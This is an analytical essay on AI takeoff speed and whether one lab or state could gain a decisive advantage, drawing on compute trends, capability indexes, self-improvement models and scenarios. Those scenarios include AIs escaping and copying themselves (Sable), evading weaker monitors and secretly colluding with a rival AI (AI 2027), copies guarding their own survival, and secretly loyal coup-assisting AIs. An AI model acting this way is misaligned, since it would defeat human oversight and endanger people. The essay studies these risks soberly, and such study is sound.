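In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight" and that better chips alone would not be enough. If so, a small team could find the missing insight at any time and exploit it at once on existing hardware.

Companies built today's AI by buying far more chips as well as better ones. The computing power, or compute, used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, accounts for a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

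The same paper estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by about two-thirds each year. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three. Multiplied together, the three trends give growth of about 40 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, software contributes 59 percent of that growth and hardware 41 percent. Without the uncertain factor of three, hardware contributes 58 percent. So the 2010 guess about where the gains would come from was not far off.

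The founding texts were much further off about how much computing it takes to find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. It also cites evidence that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some ideas help only at large scale, so a lone genius with a few computers might never learn that they work.

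The money involved has changed just as much. In 2008, Yudkowsky gave a hundred million dollars as an example of what a local strategy might need. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count from *The Economist* that American developers have canceled $85 billion worth of data-center projects over the past three years, which is 850 times Yudkowsky's figure. Bostrom worried that officials might overlook a small team on the verge of success, but a government can hardly overlook companies that build on this scale.

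The predicted glut of idle hardware has not appeared either, since the leading companies use all the chips they can get. But training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that finishes training can immediately run many copies. The Forethought paper estimates that the number of AIs the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. The founders were right to expect many copies, though they thought spare chips would make them possible.

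### Who is ahead, and for how long

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the top place in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

A new model took the lead each time, but it did not always come from a different company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase as a new lead, including some within the margin of error. The short median therefore exaggerates how often the leading company changes, but no company has gained a permanent lead.

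The race stayed close in the autumn. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Those who trail the leaders are only months behind. The table gives Epoch's estimates. "Open-weight" models are ones that anyone can download and run.

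| Comparison | Typical lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The four-month lag is a low estimate. Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and companies don't always release their best systems. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

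Even a seven-month lag is near the short end of the gaps in Bostrom's table of superpower technologies, and it gives an overwhelming advantage only if capability doubles every few weeks. Hanson's reasons for expecting close competition have held up well. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017. Engineers move between companies, and most of the companies depend on the same few chip makers. So far, rival projects have mostly built variations on one design, whereas Yudkowsky thought their designs might differ so much that they could hardly use each other's ideas.

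Ideas spread more easily than data centers, though. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. If compute becomes the main limit on progress, a country could keep its lead even if its ideas leaked and its own companies remained close to one another in capability.

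### A smooth index and sudden benchmarks

Progress looks gradual on Epoch's index but abrupt on many of the tests that go into it. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty.

Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Suppose a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A model well below that difficulty fails nearly all of them, a model well above it passes nearly all, and the score rises steeply in between. The index uses a statistical model of this general kind. As Epoch AI explains, a model earns more credit for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. In a simple version,

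score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones. With D = 150 and s = 0.3, the scores are:

| Capability | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

At 15 index points a year, a model line's score on a benchmark would rise from 5 percent to 95 percent in 16 months. This fits Epoch AI's finding that benchmark scores tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years. The index combines easy and hard tests, so it can keep rising after scores on any one of them reach the ceiling.

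Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up around April 2024 to about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace. This was roughly when companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 by November 2026, so the first 24-point gain took 29 months and the second took 15. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch has since changed its method, which makes comparisons between editions approximate.

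This is a faster trend, but hardly a discontinuity. At 15 points a year from GPT-5, a model would have reached about 169 by the time of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored five points higher, which equals four months of progress at that rate. Nothing in the record resembles an AI that leaps from below human level to far above it because someone found one missing idea.

But what AI can do in the world may still change abruptly even when an index rises smoothly. For example, if a cyberattack requires 20 steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the attack 82 percent of the time.

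The founders were also partly right about speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected AI to pass quickly from the level of an ordinary person to that of a genius. According to the Forethought paper, the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, and the best models two years later outscored people with doctorates. But two years is far longer than a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and people did most of the work of improving the models.

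### AI that does AI research

By late 2026, AI was doing much more of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company first wrote all the code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and then used agents that write entire files. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

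Other evidence supports this. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart measures only use. Evidence of results is harder to find, but Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that the share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very great effort rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in a year.

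Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at the old speed, the work as a whole would go only 35 percent faster. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to do half the work instantly.

AI may take over the easiest part of research first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging fruit. A test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, supports the comparison. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR gave six AI models a recent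 record-holding version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The models made only small contributions. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that fail.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities that help with AI research from "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They expect tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and some programming, to speed up first. Recent events fit this. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and had written the proof in a form that a computer can check. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models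 could not yet do its staff's jobs.

### When better software would be enough

A software-only explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves its own programs on a fixed stock of chips. It needs no new factories, so it is the kind of takeoff most likely to be fast. In Bostrom's formula, it requires the AI's research effort to grow faster than the difficulty of further progress.

Researchers at Forethought express this with one number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research, then when its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, whose work doubles efficiency another r times. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if r is below 1.

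The table assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the speed of research at that moment, and that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
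| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r from the history of several kinds of software and thought it was probably above 1, though they were very uncertain. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modeled what would follow, using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a central estimate of 1.2. They gave a software explosion about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years into that time. Most of their range is therefore a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

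These estimates start from the moment when AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop is now. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

- How much software improves when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
- How much AI capability improves when software does. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises their measure of capability by about 6.5 percent, so one point on Epoch's index takes about 15 percent more efficiency.
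- How much research effort increases when AI gains one index point. This is the least certain.

Each point must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive to offset the extra 15 percent it requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, the gain would be only 9 percent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The economists conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that they seem to be strengthening.

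This conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic. The recent value could be much higher than the 9 percent average over 16 points. If productivity rose only 1.5 times over the first ten points, it must have risen nearly 18 percent per point over the last six. The first quantity is also uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software has been improving ten times a year rather than three. If research effort had still only tripled, the requirement would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the reported gains would already exceed it. On the other hand, engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and helping an engineer type faster does not speed up every part of research. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so total effort may be growing much faster than the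 calculation assumes, which would make the return on effort lower.

An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Besides bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described, some improvements have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in efficiency. New algorithms may need larger experiments to test and larger training runs to exploit. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming, and that it could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The present evidence is against a software explosion already in progress, but only weakly against one within a few years.

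### A loop that runs through several companies

Early writers on AI risk expected the feedback loop of AI self-improvement to run inside one project. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically that it could instead run across an industry. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, much like the one for a disease, that measures whether a gain in AI research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain in the next round of development.

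Suppose two laboratories can each use a one-unit improvement in their current system to make their next one 0.7 units better. Alone, each would see its gains shrink every round. But if each also gets 0.4 units from the other's improvement, each improves by 1.1 units in the next round, and the gains keep growing, so the two together have an intelligence explosion that neither would have alone.

Secrecy therefore both helps and hurts a company that wants to dominate. If the two laboratories stop sharing and the transfer falls from 0.4 to 0.1, each gains only 0.8 units in the next round. The leader has protected its lead but ended the acceleration that could have made the lead decisive. To protect its lead and keep accelerating, it would need a reproduction number above 1 without outside help. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research is therefore evidence that takeoff would be fast, but not that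 it would be local.

### Harm before any takeoff, and many copies

The claim that weaker AI can do only limited harm is still true if "limited" means short of a global catastrophe, but the harm is no longer hypothetical. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Restricting access to the best models helps only for a while. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

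Systems can also cause harm that nobody ordered. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, as METR reported the following month.

It isn't obvious whether many agents running the same model should count as one agent. If they do, a popular model is already a single actor with an enormous presence, and a world with five AI companies has about five such actors. If they count separately, that world contains millions of agents that may keep each other in check.

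The copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. They therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and they would share any hidden goal that training had given them. But they receive different instructions and see different information. One copy might negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, each trying to get its client the better price.

Copies of a model with the same weights could work together against people or compete with each other, depending largely on their goals. If the goal is for the world to contain as many solved equations as possible, it doesn't matter which copy solves them, so all the copies could cooperate. But a copy whose goal is to keep itself running might treat every other copy as a competitor for the same chips.

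Grace argued that if a company sold its AI to thousands of organizations, nobody would have a decisive advantage. That is reassuring only if each copy stays loyal to its own user. If the copies shared a goal and could coordinate undetected, every sale would extend the reach of one agent, and that agent could become dominant without having developed faster than its rivals.

### AlphaGo Zero and evidence from before a threshold

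Yudkowsky and Hanson had a chance to test their views in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had started by imitating human games. The new one received only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Yudkowsky responded in "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate." AlphaGo Zero became stronger by using none of the Go knowledge people had built up over many centuries. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network in place of two. He took this as evidence that a good architecture can matter more than accumulated knowledge, and that AI can pass through the human range quickly. Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. He thought one more such tool was weak evidence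 about how many of them a mind needs to do everything people do.

Hanson's reply was reasonable for Go, where a program can easily practice millions of times and the winner is always clear. Language models have since partly borne out what each man expected. They use one fairly simple design for an enormous range of tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's view, and nobody had to enter common sense by hand, as people did for Cyc. But they learned from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson considered essential. Newer reasoning models combine both kinds of learning, starting with human text and then improving through practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

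The founders' best defense is that evidence from before a threshold is a poor guide to what follows it. If the takeoff begins when AI can do all of AI research, we can learn little about it from the years when people did most of that research. Good behavior by AI until then would not be very reassuring either, because a treacherous turn might follow.

The argument is valid, and it does not need a sharp threshold. The Forethought paper estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year and human research effort about 4 percent. Suppose AI now contributes one ten-thousandth as much as people do. Total effort then grows by about 4 percent in the first year, which looks normal, by about 10 percent in the second, and by about 135 percent in the third. AI effort grows at the same rate throughout, but at first it is too small to noticeably affect the total.

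The record still matters despite this defense, because the founders also expected things before the threshold, such as small teams and very different designs, that did not happen. If someone began at even odds on a local takeoff, and thought a close race between companies was 50 percent likely if one is coming and 90 percent likely if not, seeing a close race should lower their probability of a local takeoff from 50 to about 36 percent. That is a real change, but not enough to justify certainty.

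### Signs of a late takeoff

The slope of a capability chart can't settle whether a fast takeoff is near. In Burtsev's model, a large budget can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification, while a loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary growth. These measurements would be more useful:

| Measurement | Growth that depends on more people and chips | A fast takeoff getting under way |
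|---|---|---|
| Progress while staff and compute stay fixed | Slows down | Speeds up |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | Stays below the requirement, perhaps 15% | Rises above it and stays there |
| Time from finding an improvement to using it in the next system | Months | Weeks, then days |

The last row limits how sudden a takeoff could be. With a reproduction number of 1.5, extra progress in Burtsev's model can't double faster than once every 1.7 development cycles, however much compute a company has. If a cycle takes six months, each doubling takes at least about ten months. A takeoff within days would need cycles of hours or days, or a far higher reproduction number.

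To tell whether the takeoff was also local, one would have to compare the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and see whether the leader's advantage grew once AI did most of the research.

The companies hold most of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and how many of their technical advances come from AI. In November 2026, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict the next piece of text, had changed over time, and proposed using it to track the pace of progress. This would help, but perplexity describes models after their first stage of training, so it would miss improvements from later stages, which have produced many recent gains. Outside tests may not fill the gap. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant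 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

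## Who still relies on the assumptions, and for which danger

Nobody yet knows whether a fast, local takeoff is coming, so anyone planning for advanced AI has to guess. Many still guess that the first project to build superintelligence will be able to dominate the world, but they disagree about whether the machine or its owners would then be in charge.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts' public statements into three groups. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep the machine under control. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or lose power permanently. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much of the work people do, while countries and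 markets carry on much as before.

The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about speed. Both expect AI to take over AI research soon, and progress to accelerate when it does. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance camp also accepts that nobody could control a misaligned superintelligence, but expects engineers to solve alignment in time.

Some people don't fit neatly into one group. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage over its rivals, which is close to the dominance doctrine. But he has also estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe, including catastrophe caused by deliberate misuse. The extinction doctrine also covers people who expect control to slip away gradually, with no single winner.

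### When the machine wins

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the founding argument to apply to trained neural networks. In his early work, Yudkowsky worried that programmers would give an AI the wrong goal. Engineers now adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

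The book tells a story about an AI called Sable. During a long run on 200,000 chips, Sable works out how to escape. It copies itself to outside computers, earns money and recruits human helpers. Later it releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment. For much of the story, Sable gains power without making itself smarter, so the takeover doesn't begin with an intelligence explosion.

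The book's main argument depends more on AI crossing a threshold of ability than on how quickly it gets there. As in Yudkowsky's earlier work, engineers get only one chance with an AI strong enough to kill them. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this depends on a sudden jump in ability that the book hardly defends. She has a point, because slower progress would make the last untested step smaller, though engineers would still have to take it.

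The argument doesn't need a single winner either, since it applies to anyone who builds such a system. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that many equally powerful AIs with different goals would not protect us. A reply on the Bayesian Investor blog singles out his concern that they might cooperate closely enough to act as one. They could divide the world among themselves and leave people out. This is plausible if people have nothing left to offer, but before then an AI might gain more by exposing its rivals' plot to the humans who control the power supply.

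*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, relies much more on speed. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its AIs to help build the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 system at about 50 times human speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. Superintelligence arrives within months of AI that can replace the best programmers. That is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, though it leaves a government little time to react.

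In AI 2027, Agent-4's goals come from training that rewards successful research more reliably than it rewards honesty. Agent-4 remembers and reasons in long lists of numbers that people can't read, so its makers must rely on weaker AIs to watch it. The makers find evidence that it is working against them and must decide whether to stop, with a Chinese project only months behind.

The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and its next AI secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two misaligned systems get their governments to accept a joint successor that serves the AIs, and it later kills nearly everyone. This catastrophe has a fast takeoff but two competing AIs. In the other ending, the company goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read and eventually builds an aligned superintelligence. This prevents a misaligned takeover, but a small committee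 of officials and executives controls the superintelligence, which gives them enormous power.

Espionage helps keep the race close. According to the interview summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thinks China may well steal the weights of a leading American model. The summary adds that security experts inside the top laboratories already assume foreign spies have got in. If they are right, a single winner is less likely, but the leader would also have less time to slow down if it chose to.

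After a fast takeoff in software, AI systems would still need to gain power in the physical world. Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems to build a robot economy within months, according to notes by Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, on her interview with him. They would convert car factories to make robots, and at first might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. He compares this to wartime factory conversions, which took longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its goal of a bomber an hour until 1944. Better planning could save a lot of that time, but factories would still have to wait for machine tools and materials.

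Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, retains the most of the founding assumptions. In his "Foom and Doom" posts (2025), he predicts that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a simpler, much more efficient method that learns more like the human brain and needs few chips. He guesses that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research, which sixty people could do in six months. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, where closing the same gap takes millions of person-years.

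Byrnes thinks language models behave fairly well because they learn to imitate people. A brain-like system would learn mainly by pursuing rewards and would lack the social instincts that make most people care about others. Nobody knows how to program those instincts. He therefore expects such a system to be ruthless by default, and he studies how human social instincts work.

The recent record of language-model companies, including the close race between them, is only weak evidence for or against this forecast, because Byrnes is describing a different technology. He assumes a fast and local takeoff, but his argument about ruthlessness doesn't require the takeoff to be local. If ten groups found the method at once, they would have ten ruthless systems and even less time to learn how to make one safe.

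### When people win

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers hesitated to use force, which robots that obeyed only the president would not have done, and lawmakers got into the building and voted against the decree within about three hours.

That is the central worry of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. The report describes three ways AI could help someone seize power:

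- A head of state or company openly builds a workforce of AIs that are loyal to one person rather than to the law.
- Someone secretly trains an AI to serve them, and it passes the loyalty on when it helps to build its successors. By the time the army uses these systems, nobody else may know.
- A small group has exclusive access to the best AI and uses it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

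The danger from exclusive access relies most on the founding argument, because it is greatest if one project has a fast takeoff that others can't match. Open loyalty relies on that argument much less, since a president could use AI no better than that of neighboring countries, provided that the army and police depend on it. A secret loyalty could also work in a slow takeoff, which might give it more time to spread.

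The report's main safeguards are rules and audits. Developers would train AIs to refuse to help anyone with a coup, and outsiders would check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several people or institutions would need to approve the most dangerous uses, and governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier. The rules are useful against a president who only rents the system, but much weaker against someone who controls the training and can remove the refusals. The audits therefore have to cover the company's own leaders.

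Davidson has also stressed that democracies are slow. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he asks whether elections, courts and legislatures can still govern when military and political crises unfold at machine speed.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the same problem by imagining all the discoveries of the century after 1925 arriving in ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Politicians still think at the normal speed, so they have as little time to think as if everyone in the real century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours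 would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that everything depends on whether we align AI. The challenges they list include takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and new weapons. They keep the assumption of a fast takeoff, but their argument doesn't depend on it producing a single winner. They expect a century of technological progress within a decade, which is slower than the takeoff in the founding texts but still leaves little time to change a constitution.

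People often reply that an aligned superintelligence could solve the political problems too. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some solutions work only in advance. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it, but a country that has already won has much less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to spread data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. This would make a takeover by one government harder, but it would also give more parties access to dangerous systems.

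### Could a state really win?

Some American advisers want the United States to reach superintelligence before China does. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that rivals would try to prevent this. Other countries could spy on the leading project, corrupt its software or, if that failed, attack its data centers. They would act because the leader might succeed and dominate them, or might lose control and endanger everyone. The threat of sabotage would discourage any country from trying for a monopoly.

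This argument reverses the founding premise. It holds that because a single winner would be so powerful, other countries will prevent one from emerging. But deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and a government that sees AI as one more industry has no reason to risk a war over a data center. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, wrote in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the Chinese leadership had not clearly said whether it wanted this kind of AI, and treated AI as one priority among many.

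Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to a winning state. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed whether AI could let one country disarm another. According to Rodriguez's notes on the episode, they thought AI might help but doubted that any attacker could be nearly certain of success. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. An attack on the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons is more plausible, but nobody can rehearse it on the real target. A general planning such a strike would need it to work the first time, which is the same difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares see in alignment.

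Even a 95 percent success rate would be far too low. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, so a strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30, enough to destroy many of the attacker's largest cities.

Mateusz separates several claims that people who favor a race tend to treat as one. It may be possible in principle to build an AI that gives a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, but that doesn't show that the United States could build one soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, that its victory would be good, or that racing would still be its best choice after China responded. He most doubts that the United States could do it in practice. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still didn't get the governments it wanted.

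These wars are weaker evidence than they look. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, and failed at the much longer job of building new ones. A country that only wanted to stop its rivals from developing superintelligence might not need to govern them. Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age tools and have driven off outsiders, but he concedes that industrial countries have had little to gain there. The nuclear argument is better, because it applies to the rival that matters most and doesn't depend on an occupation.

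His main point still holds, though. If neither side can win, a race may leave both with more dangerous weapons and no more security, much as in the Cold War. A leader with a large but not decisive advantage would still have to bargain or fight a war with heavy losses.

Mateusz adds that AI could still be catastrophic even if no state can use it to dominate the others. A government that wants to spread its values needs to win with losses its own citizens will accept, and it needs the other country's people alive. A misaligned AI might need neither, though it would still risk a nuclear strike on its data centers unless it could hide copies of itself or make its attack look like someone else's. So one can reject the dominance doctrine and still accept the extinction doctrine.

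### Bostrom's later position

Bostrom still expects AI to advance quickly, but his recent proposals don't assume that one project will win. In Gulan Media's interview *Frontier AI Models Are Starting to Become Situationally Aware* (2026), he said he expects rapid development and listed three kinds of risk: a misaligned breakthrough system, people who use AI to build weapons or run totalitarian regimes, and wider problems that arise when many AI-powered organizations compete. Asked what he had become less sure of, he said he had learned that AI stays roughly human-level, and able to hold a conversation, for at least several years before superintelligence.

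Bostrom's main concern about control is now partly about ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Rivals who owned part of the leading company might be less inclined to race against it, and investors everywhere would have a reason to oppose a takeover. Bostrom puts the idea forward without great confidence, and wrote in a preamble that he wanted to develop it mainly so that people could compare it with other options.

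Bostrom acknowledges the danger of a government project. Harry Truman didn't know about the Manhattan Project until he became president, even though he had been vice president. Bostrom writes that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. A purely American project would also exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership, even if every American had an equal share.

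Shareholding spreads profits more easily than it spreads control. Bostrom illustrates his proposal with three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example and that voting rights should ideally be widespread too, but founders would have strong reason to ask for the shares with the most votes.

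The proposal also works only if no singleton emerges, or if the singleton respects property. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that capitalism can continue after superintelligence only if many independent agents go on trading under human law. A singleton could redistribute everything, regardless of who owns the shares. Bostrom replies that he designed the model mainly for the years before full superintelligence. That is reasonable, but one company might gain the power to ignore its shareholders during those same years.

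He leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. A single leader could more easily stop to test a dangerous system, but competition would limit what any one company could do to everyone else. He adds that regulation can't keep up with a fast takeoff, and that the result then depends more on the values and competence of the people in charge.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. That leaves little time for the kind of pause he finds most attractive, in which the leader uses up its lead on safety work. He worries more about other pauses. A government that halts civilian AI but exempts its military might make a coup easier, and the strong enforcement needed for a worldwide ban could push the world toward totalitarianism.

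The paper's main argument is about how much risk is worth taking. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. Immediate development then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

In his more detailed models, where delay can make AI safer, he often recommends a short pause once AGI exists. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

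These figures are about death, so we can learn little from them about power. Bostrom includes the quality of life afterward, but if life under a permanent dictatorship were one-tenth as good as life now, the threshold would fall only from 97 to 71 percent, because people would live under it for 1,400 years. The calculation also covers only people already alive. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the effect on humanity's long-term survival and that other factors would matter to an overall judgment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His alarm is understandable, since people can easily quote a result like 97 percent without its conditions.

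### The same lead in different hands

The table compares what each argument needs and what its proponents want people to do.

| Argument | Fast takeoff? | Single winner? | Who holds the advantage | Alignment solved? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Helps, but not essential | No | One or more AIs | No | Worldwide ban |
| *AI 2027*, racing ending | Yes | No, two AIs make a deal | The AIs | No | Slower, more open development |
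| Byrnes | Yes | Likely, but not essential | A brain-like AI | No | Research on social instincts |
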